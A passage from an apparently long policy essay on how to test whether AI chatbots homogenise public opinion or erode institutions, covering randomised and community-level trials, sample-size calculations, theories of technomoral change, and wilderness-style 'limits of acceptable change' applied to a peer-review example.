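Switching the algorithm off did not have the opposite effect. The algorithm had led people to follow conservative activists, whom they kept following after returning to the chronological feed. The researchers detected no effect on which party people supported. The University of St.Gallen's *Algorithm on X effects political views in the USA* suggests that party loyalty may take much longer to change than opinions on current issues.

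The asymmetry casts doubt on what we can learn from the Meta trials, which mostly took something away from people who had used Facebook for years. Scimex's *The algorithmic feed on X could be shifting political views toward conservatism* notes that the trials could not determine whether the algorithm had already shaped those people's views. If using a chatbot has changed how someone sees a debate, taking the chatbot away for six weeks may change nothing, and a provider could mistake a lasting effect for no effect.

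### Trials of chatbots

The nearest equivalent for a chatbot is a four-week trial that OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab reported in 2025. About 1,000 people used ChatGPT every day. The researchers randomly assigned them to text or one of two styles of voice, and to different kinds of conversation, then measured loneliness, time spent with other people, emotional dependence and problematic use. Heavier users tended to be lonelier and more dependent, but people chose how much to use the chatbot, so this doesn't show that heavier use made them lonelier.

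The trial shows that a provider and a university can run a randomised experiment with a real product for a month. But it provides little evidence about population-level harm, because it did not measure political opinions and had no group without a chatbot. It was also too small. With 500 people in each of two groups, the smallest difference researchers could reliably detect was about 0.18 SD, nearly six times the estimated effect of leaving Facebook.

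*Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes three layers of evaluation: what a system can do, how people interact with it, and its effect on wider systems such as public knowledge. The studies of text similarity described earlier belong to the first layer. The OpenAI and MIT trial belongs to the second, as would a larger trial of the same kind.

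Outsiders could adapt Piccardi's method to chatbots. For example, a browser extension might add a competing view to answers on disputed questions, and researchers could then track users' opinions. The extension wouldn't reach people who use a chatbot through a phone app, and the provider could break it by changing the website. Researchers would probably need the provider's cooperation, or a law compelling it, to run a year-long trial with tens of thousands of people.

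Withdrawing a chatbot would be less informative than altering it, because people would find substitutes. When Allcott and colleagues took people off Instagram, the time they shifted to other social apps was more than half of the time the control group spent on Instagram. For Facebook, the shift to other social and news apps was about a quarter. The share could be higher for chatbots, because rival models give similar answers.

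### Why comparing individuals can miss the effect

All these experiments compare individuals, which works well when a treatment affects only the person who receives it, but opinions spread from person to person. In 2010, researchers sent 61 million Facebook users a message encouraging them to vote. *Social influence and political mobilization* reports that the message directly led about 60,000 more people to vote, and that another 280,000 voted because a friend had received it. Simply comparing people who got the message with people who didn't would have missed more than four-fifths of the effect. It would also have understated the direct effect if some of the control group were friends of people who got the message.

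A similar problem affected the trial of the chronological feed, which could change one person's feed but not the conversation around them. As Iyer (2023) explains in *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies*, people with the chronological feed still saw posts that their friends had chosen to share after reading algorithmic feeds.

Field experiments can also miss harms that arise when institutions respond to mass behaviour. Suppose a local newspaper would close if half its readers switched to AI summaries. A trial that gave summaries to 1% of readers would leave the newspaper open, and both groups would go on benefiting from its reporting. The researchers would correctly find that the summaries had little effect on the people who received them, but the newspaper would still close after a full release. Allcott and colleagues warn that their own study has a similar limitation,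 because the news media might cover different things if everyone lost Facebook at once.

### Randomising whole communities

A better design is to randomise communities instead of individuals. A provider could give everyone in some towns a version of its chatbot that offers more varied answers, and leave other towns with the ordinary version. The measured effect would then include any influence that people in the same town have on one another when they talk.

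Researchers can learn more by also varying the share of people in each town who get the new version. Suppose support for some policy averages 50 on a scale from 0 to 100. A new version of a chatbot raises its own users' support by 2 points. Conversations spread the effect, adding 1 point for everybody if the whole town uses the new version and proportionately less if only some do. The trial would produce these averages:

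| Share of town given the new version | People with the new version | People without it |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | – | 50.00 |
| 25% | 52.25 | 50.25 |
| 75% | 52.75 | 50.75 |
| 100% | 53.00 | – |

Within any one town, support differs by 2 points between people with and without the new version, but releasing it to everyone raises support by 3. Researchers can detect the missing point by comparing people without the new version in different towns. Their support is 50.75 where most of their neighbours have it and 50 where nobody does.

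If the trial stopped at 75%, the researchers would have to extrapolate to full release. In this example they could extend a straight line, but their estimate would be wrong if a newspaper closed when 80% of its readers had switched.

A third option is a staggered release. Companies often launch a product in one region at a time, so a provider could draw the order by lot. Regions still waiting would serve as the control group for those that already had the new version, and every region would eventually get it. The control group disappears once the release is complete, so if the last region gets the chatbot after six months, the trial can't show what happens after two years. The method also has to be used at launch, so it is mostly too late for today's chatbots, but a provider could still use it for its next model or a major new feature.

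None of these designs would capture influence that spreads from one community to another. People in every town read the same national newspapers and watch the same films. If journalists in the capital all consult the same chatbot, people in the control towns will also read the articles it influenced.

### How many people would it take?

Suppose researchers want to detect a shift in average opinion of 0.02 SD, about as much as American affective polarisation grows in a year. They want an 80% chance of finding it if it exists and accept a 5% chance of a false alarm. With individuals randomised to two equal groups, the number needed in each is:

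n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / 0.02² = 39,200

The numbers 1.96 and 0.84 are the bell-curve values for the 5% significance level and 80% power. Because the formula squares the effect, halving the effect would quadruple the required sample.

Randomising communities takes more people, because neighbours tend to resemble one another and each extra person from the same town adds less information. The intra-cluster correlation, ρ, measures the resemblance as the share of all variation in opinion that lies between communities and not within them. If researchers survey m people in each community, they have to multiply the sample by 1 + (m − 1)ρ. With 200 people per community and a correlation of only 0.01:

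39,200 × (1 + 199 × 0.01) ≈ 117,000

That means 586 communities in each group. Surveying more people in each community would not help much. Even with an unlimited number, the researchers would need 392 communities in each group, or 784 in all, which is more than Britain's 650 parliamentary constituencies.

Researchers can reduce these numbers substantially if they already know a good deal about the participants. The smallest effect on affective polarisation that Nyhan and colleagues could detect was 0.019 SD, although by the simple formula a trial of 23,377 people should detect nothing smaller than about 0.037. They did better because people's earlier answers and backgrounds predicted much of the variation in their later answers. The improvement implies that only about 27% of the variance was left unexplained. With the same advantage, and assuming that earlier surveys predict the differences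 between communities equally well, the numbers become:

| Design | People per group, one survey | People per group, with earlier data |
|---|---|---|
| Randomise individuals | 39,200 | 10,600 |
| Randomise communities of 200 | 117,000 | 32,000 |

A large provider could meet the requirements in the second column, though doing so would still be expensive. The effect may also be larger in a community trial, because it includes what people pass on to one another. If that doubled the effect to 0.04 SD, the trial would need only a quarter of the sample.

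Incomplete compliance also increases the number of people a trial needs. In the deactivation trial, some people logged in anyway, so the payment cut use by about 83%. With the same compliance, an effect of 0.02 SD would shrink to less than 0.017 SD in the comparison between groups, and the simple trial would need about 57,000 people in each group.

These figures apply to a shift in average opinion, but homogenisation is a fall in the spread of opinions. If opinions follow a bell curve, detecting a 2% fall in variance, the limit in the earlier outcome case, takes about 77,000 people per group. That is twice as many as detecting a shift of 0.02 SD in the average. Surveying the same people before and after would again reduce the number, because researchers could check whether those with unusual opinions had moved furthest.

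### Which claims could a trial support?

To support an outcome-bounding claim, a trial has to rule out effects above a limit, which is a different task from detecting an effect. Suppose the limit is 0.02 SD. If the chatbot has no effect, a trial with about 31,000 people per group has an 80% chance of showing, with 95% confidence, that the effect is below the limit. If the true effect is half the limit, the trial needs about 124,000 people per group, because the gap between the effect and the limit is half as wide. A provider whose chatbot has an effect just below the limit could hardly ever prove that it is below. Regulators should expect this and be wary of small trials that find "no significant effect", since a small enough trial will nearly always find that.

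Trials could supply two of the numbers the outcome case needed. Randomising individuals would show how much the chatbot affects its users, and varying the share treated in each town would show how much it affects everyone else. The provider would still have to assume that the effects continued after the trial, that its next model behaved like the one tested, and that no important effects spread through national institutions. The longest of the Meta trials lasted three months, and nobody knows how to extrapolate from that to ten years.

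Field experiments are best suited to testing the narrower claim that no practicable change to a chatbot's design would reduce the harm by much more. Both groups in such a trial keep a chatbot, so fewer people leave for a rival, and the trial compares the options the provider must choose between. An outside panel should pick the designs, given what happened when academics proposed new ones to Meta. Wagner's other conditions for independent research would also apply: the company should not be the only funder, and the researchers should be able to analyse the raw data, within the limits of privacy law, and decide which results to finish first.

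Trials are also a promising way to measure whether AI erodes an institution, provided that the institution has many separate branches. A government could give an AI adviser to some welfare offices this year and to the others next year. Before the second group gets it, officials in both groups would explain a sample of decisions without the adviser's help, and their explanations would be scored. If the adviser lowered offices' average scores by half the standard deviation across offices, about 63 offices in each group would be enough to detect the effect. The same method wouldn't work for a supreme court or a national broadcaster, because there is only one of each.

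## How can harmful drift be told from benign change?

Even a large, well-run trial can show only that a chatbot changed people's opinions, not that the change was harmful. A safety case must define the harm it covers, and people often change their minds without being harmed.

Suppose a country is evenly split on whether antibiotics cure colds. People ask their chatbots, and soon 95% know that antibiotics don't. The country is also evenly split on whether adults have a duty to take in their elderly parents, and after years of chatbot advice 95% think they have none. The effective number of views falls from 2 to about 1.2 on both questions, so an index of variety can't distinguish the two changes. But most people would see the agreement about antibiotics as learning, and many would worry about the agreement about parents.

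Agreement on a medical question isn't always safe either. Until the 1980s, most doctors blamed stomach ulcers on stress and acid. Two Australian researchers suspected a bacterium, and they were right. If every researcher had consulted the same chatbot, trained on the textbooks of the day, fewer might have looked for a bacterial cause.

The same change can help one person and harm another. *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances* (2024) found that AI suggestions led Indian participants to adopt Western writing styles. An Indian company writing to American customers may want a Western style, while an Indian novelist may not.

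### Hard and soft impacts

Swierstra (2015), in *Identifying the normative challenges posed by technology's 'soft' impacts*, explains why regulators struggle with such cases. Companies and policymakers accept responsibility for an impact most readily when they can quantify it, everyone agrees that it is harmful, and the technology directly causes it. An exploding reactor meets all three conditions. He calls such impacts "hard" and the rest "soft", and observes that soft impacts often end up as nobody's responsibility.

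Homogenisation is a loss of variety, which researchers can measure. But people disagree about whether losing some variety is harmful, and more precise measurement won't settle that disagreement. Users also help to bring the loss about.

What counts as a hard or soft impact also changes over time. According to Swierstra, people long regarded anything "unnatural" as clearly harmful and hardly noticed whether a technology was sustainable, whereas engineers and policymakers now do the reverse. He warns that powerful organisations use the distinction to choose which impacts they will answer for.

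### When technology changes the standard

The contraceptive pill is a standard example of technology changing the morals by which people judge it. By the dominant standards of the 1950s, it looked like a cause of moral decay because it let women have sex outside marriage without fear of pregnancy. The critics were right that sexual morality would change, but people's standards changed too, and many now regard what the critics feared as women's liberation. Swierstra (2013), in *Nanotechnology and Technomoral Change*, concludes that people need "moral resilience", an attitude that is both robust and flexible.

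A change can be bad even if people have got used to it. Danaher and Sætra (2023), in *Mechanisms of Techno-Moral Change*, identify six ways in which technology alters moral beliefs and habits, such as adding new options or shifting the balance of power in relationships. They distinguish these beliefs and habits from what is actually right, which may never change. Van de Poel (2022), in *Understanding value change*, says that a change in values can be progress, regress or morally neutral, or people may be too uncertain to judge it, sometimes because they lack experience of the technology. People will often be too uncertain to judge the changes that chatbots cause. A safety case can record this uncertainty, but a provider shouldn't count it as evidence of safety.

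New technology can also show that an accepted definition of harm is too narrow. *Understanding Technology-Induced Value Change* (van de Poel and Kudina, 2022) describes the 2013 launch of Google Glass, glasses with a camera. Google thought of privacy as the wearer's control over their own data. But people near the wearer couldn't tell whether the camera was filming them, and they began to define privacy in new ways. A provider's list of harms to public opinion could have similar gaps, so outsiders must be able to add to it.

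### Loss against a fixed baseline

The simplest test is to measure variety in a chosen year and count any later fall as harm. Fixing the year guards against forgetting how much variety there used to be. In 1995 the fisheries scientist Daniel Pauly described a "shifting baseline syndrome", in which each generation of his colleagues treated the fish stocks at the start of their own careers as normal, and so underestimated how much had disappeared over several generations. People who grow up with chatbots might likewise take a narrower range of opinion for granted.

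But choosing a year as the reference point doesn't make the opinions people held then morally right. A regulator that set out in 1850 to preserve the variety of American opinion on slavery would have recorded the later consensus against slavery as a loss.

People may also idealise the past when a new technology alarms them. In Plato's *Phaedrus*, as Swierstra recounts, Socrates warns that writing will weaken people's memories and give the masses access to knowledge meant for their natural rulers. In 1941, an American paediatrician concluded that more than half the children she had studied were severely addicted to crime dramas on radio and film. The psychologist Amy Orben describes such panics as a repeating cycle in which politicians turn to scientists for answers, the scientists start almost from scratch, and the next technology arrives before they have finished.

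This history is a good reason to be sceptical of alarm about chatbots, but it doesn't show that they are harmless. Socrates was probably right that people who write things down memorise less, though few of us would give up writing to remember more. A fall below a fixed baseline should prompt an investigation, but it doesn't by itself show that the change is harmful.

### Would people endorse the change?

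An investigator could ask people whether they approve of how their views have changed. Van de Poel gives the example of a smoker who wants a cigarette but wishes they didn't. Similarly, someone might enjoy a chatbot's confident answers but regret relying on them after learning that millions of others had received the same ones.

People asked whether they endorse a change will answer using their current standards, which the technology may have shaped. Van de Poel describes a thought experiment by the philosopher Graham Oddie, in which people who care about one another adjust their desires until they all want the same things. This seems a promising basis for shared values, except that if one member cares only about himself, everyone else may end up wanting whatever he wants. A chatbot that influenced everyone and never adjusted to anyone could have the same effect, and the whole population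 might then sincerely endorse the result.

Knowing what people wanted before a change helps to tell harmful drift from benign change. Van de Poel cites evidence that private values in the Netherlands had already begun to shift when the pill arrived in about 1963, even though the public norm was still conservative. People's approval of the pill was therefore not simply a result of its introduction. For chatbots, researchers could ask people now which changes in their own views they would regret, then show them their answers in five years.

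Asking people in surveys what they think others believe can also help to distinguish conformity from learning. Van de Poel discusses "pluralistic ignorance", in which people follow a norm they privately reject because each assumes that everyone else supports it. For example, female genital cutting is widespread in Sudan, Djibouti and Burkina Faso, although surveys there find little support for it. If people's public statements converged while their private opinions stayed varied, conformity would be the more likely explanation. But these surveys can't detect conformity once people have come to believe the views they adopted to fit in.

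### Persuasion or bypassing judgement

Another test is whether the AI brought about the change by giving people reasons to weigh or by influencing them without engaging their judgement. The biased autocomplete tools described earlier seem to have bypassed judgement, since they shifted the opinions even of people who accepted none of the suggestions. This test has a big advantage over the others, because a regulator could use it to object to such a tool without deciding which opinions are correct.

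However, much ordinary learning would fail a strict version of this test. Few people who know that antibiotics don't cure colds have examined the evidence, and most trust a doctor. *A Theory of Information, Variation* (2025) identifies the danger as people treating one AI model's synthesised answer as a primary source of truth. Trusting doctors is safer because a patient can get a second opinion from someone who trained elsewhere and makes different mistakes. Rival chatbots may not provide that protection if they give similar answers.

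The test can also miss homogenisation. A chatbot might give ten million people the same honest arguments about caring for parents, and each person might weigh them carefully and agree. The chatbot would not have bypassed anyone's judgement, but views across the country would still have become less varied. Van de Poel argues more generally that explaining why values changed doesn't settle whether the change was good, though people's reasons for changing can help us judge it.

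### Can the change be reversed?

A mistake matters less if people can undo it. Van de Poel and Kudina discuss the early internet, whose users and designers valued keeping everything forever. Then people began to lose jobs over old photographs. In 2014 Europeans gained a "right to be forgotten", which lets them ask for some information about themselves to be removed. This partial reversal took about 20 years. A chatbot provider might release dozens of models in that time.

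Some researchers expect culture to recover without new laws. In *AI与人*, an article in China's Science and Technology Daily, Liu (2026) reports that the cognitive anthropologist Alberto Acerbi holds this view. Acerbi points out that new cultures have kept emerging on a smaller scale, even though the number of languages has fallen during globalisation. Liu adds that people want to be distinctive, and that many now avoid words and phrases that sound like AI.

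*The Homogenizing Effect of Large Language Models on Human Expression and Thought* (2025) argues instead that convergence grows as people rely on the same models in many parts of their lives. Another reply, which Liu attributes to Zhivar Sourati and others, is that earlier technologies carried information while generative AI also shapes it. The college application essays described earlier also weaken the optimists' case, because the later essays had more varied words but less varied ideas. People who avoid AI-sounding phrases may be resisting convergence only in their wording. New subcultures also don't bring back languages that have been lost.

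Nobody has followed chatbot users for long enough to settle this. If Acerbi is right, variety should recover after any early fall, or new kinds of variety should appear. Researchers could check for both.

Reversibility is a better guide to how cautious a provider should be than to whether a change is harmful. A change can be good even if it can't be reversed, as when people stop believing that antibiotics cure colds.

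### Does an institution still do its job?

Institutions are easier to judge because they exist for a purpose. Courts are supposed to decide cases according to law and give reasons. If judges can no longer explain their decisions, something has gone wrong, whether or not the public minds.

But people can redefine what counts as performing a function. Danaher and Sætra describe how mechanical ventilators let doctors keep a patient's body alive after the brain had stopped working, which preserved organs for transplant. Doctors and ethicists had to decide whether this was acceptable, which led to a new definition of death, brain death. *Conceptual Mediation in Technomoral Change*, a reply to Danaher and Sætra, uses the same example to argue that technology's moral effects depend partly on the concepts people apply. If a hospital may take vital organs only from the dead, taking them from these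 patients might comply with that rule under the new definition but not the old one. Similarly, a court could claim that it still gives reasons if a judge only approves reasons written by an AI system. Someone therefore has to define the function before the technology arrives, or at least before anyone assesses its effects.

### Limits of acceptable change

Wilderness managers have a method for making such decisions in advance. In the late 1970s the US government required managers of parks and wilderness areas to work out how many visitors each area could take. But researchers found that an area's condition also depended on many other factors, including how visitors travelled, how they behaved and the size of their groups. Sidney Frissell, who had studied campsites in the Boundary Waters Canoe Area, had suggested another approach in his 1963 thesis. He reasoned that some deterioration is inevitable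 if people may visit at all, so managers should decide how much to tolerate and act when the damage reaches that limit.

Stankey, Cole and colleagues (1985), in *The Limits of Acceptable Change (LAC) System for Wilderness Planning*, turned this idea into a nine-step procedure. Managers first ask the public what it values about the area. They then choose indicators, survey current conditions and set a limit for each indicator. A limit might be that hikers should meet no more than two other groups a day on at least 90% of summer days. Managers then compare possible plans, carry one out and monitor the results.

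The limit marks the worst acceptable condition. Cole and Stankey (1998), in *Historical Development of Limits of Acceptable Change*, explain that the method suits situations where two goals conflict, such as protecting a wilderness and letting people enjoy it. Managers must decide which goal will ultimately take priority. If it is protection, they let visitors cause some damage until conditions reach the limit, then restrict visits as much as necessary.

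Managers also set limits on conditions they can control, such as the number of encounters, rather than on experiences such as solitude. An AI regulator could likewise set limits on what chatbots do, not on people's opinions. Stankey and colleagues add that managers shouldn't routinely accept existing damage when they set limits. Following this rule helps to prevent baselines from shifting.

Cole and Stankey say that the method doesn't work when the desirable state keeps changing, especially if no undisturbed place remains for comparison. That describes public opinion fairly well in a country where most people use chatbots. The method is more promising for a single institution.

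### An example from peer review

Suppose an academic journal sends each manuscript to three experts for peer review before publication, and some of them want to use an AI tool. Authors want faster decisions, while readers want the reviewers to catch serious errors. The journal consults authors, reviewers and readers, who agree that catching errors should take priority.

As an indicator, they choose the share of serious errors that at least one of the three reviewers finds in test manuscripts. Without AI, each reviewer finds 30% of the errors. If they work independently, together they find:

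1 − 0.7³ = 66%

The group decides to tolerate a fall to 60%. The AI tool finds 40% of errors, more than any reviewer does, and reviewers who use it report exactly what it finds. If the tool's misses are unrelated to those of the unaided reviewers, the results are:

| Reviewers using the tool | Errors that at least one reviewer finds |
|---|---|
| None | 66% |
| One | 71% |
| Two | 58% |
| All three | 40% |

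The journal should let only one reviewer use the tool. A second reviewer who used it would get the same findings, and the journal would lose an independent reader.

Suppose that after ten years of using AI in their other work, reviewers have lost some of their skill and find only 20% of errors unaided. Three unaided reviewers would find 49%, and letting one use the tool would raise this to 62%. Both figures are below the 66% that reviewers found before the tool existed, and the journal now depends on the tool to stay within its limit. An editor who compared only the 49% and the 62% would miss this decline and conclude that AI had improved peer review.

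All these figures are invented, but a journal could measure real ones by sending out manuscripts with known errors. Peer review does more than catch errors, so the journal would also need other indicators, such as whether reviewers can defend their recommendations to an editor without the tool and whether they still recommend unconventional work. Authors, reviewers and readers may disagree about how much unconventional work a journal should publish, so they need to deliberate before they see the results.

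### Who may decide?

Van de Poel asks who has the right to judge whether a change in values is good, and whether experts or a democratic process should decide. If a provider defines harmful drift, it judges its own influence and can choose a definition under which its product already passes. A government has a different conflict of interest, since it could describe growing agreement with its policies as learning and growing agreement with the opposition as homogenisation. Even deciding which questions are factual and which concern contested values would give officials considerable power over public debate.

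Wilderness planners tried to share this power. Ashor (1985), in *Recreation Management in the Bob Marshall Wilderness Complex*, studied a trial that combined limits of acceptable change with planning alongside the people affected. Managers had seldom carried out earlier wilderness plans, so they hoped this approach would make the plan more acceptable and easier to put into practice.

An institution can do something similar, as long as it includes outsiders who depend on it. Judges with a backlog may be happy to let AI write their reasons, so people who bring cases to court should help to set the limits. A whole country has no obvious group of outsiders to include. A randomly chosen panel of citizens, with access to experts and a duty to publish its reasons, would be less biased than a provider or a minister. But many of its members would have formed their views with help from chatbots, and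 some would probably consult one while serving. Inviting people who rarely use chatbots and publishing minority opinions would reduce this problem but not remove it.

The government should have a narrower role in public opinion than in institutions. It can reasonably ban covert slanting, require providers to disclose how they instruct their models, and fund an independent office to measure the variety of opinion. It should not decide how many people should hold an opinion. A limit on how much variety may be lost comes close to that, because officials would have to decide which opinions count as different.

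Whoever sets the limits will sometimes need to revise them. Van de Poel recommends keeping technologies adaptable because people learn more about what matters as they gain experience, and Stankey and colleagues expect managers to revise their standards as information improves. But a provider should not be able to relax a limit on its own product. After any change, the old indicator should still be published so that people can check later whether they had learned something or had merely got used to a loss.
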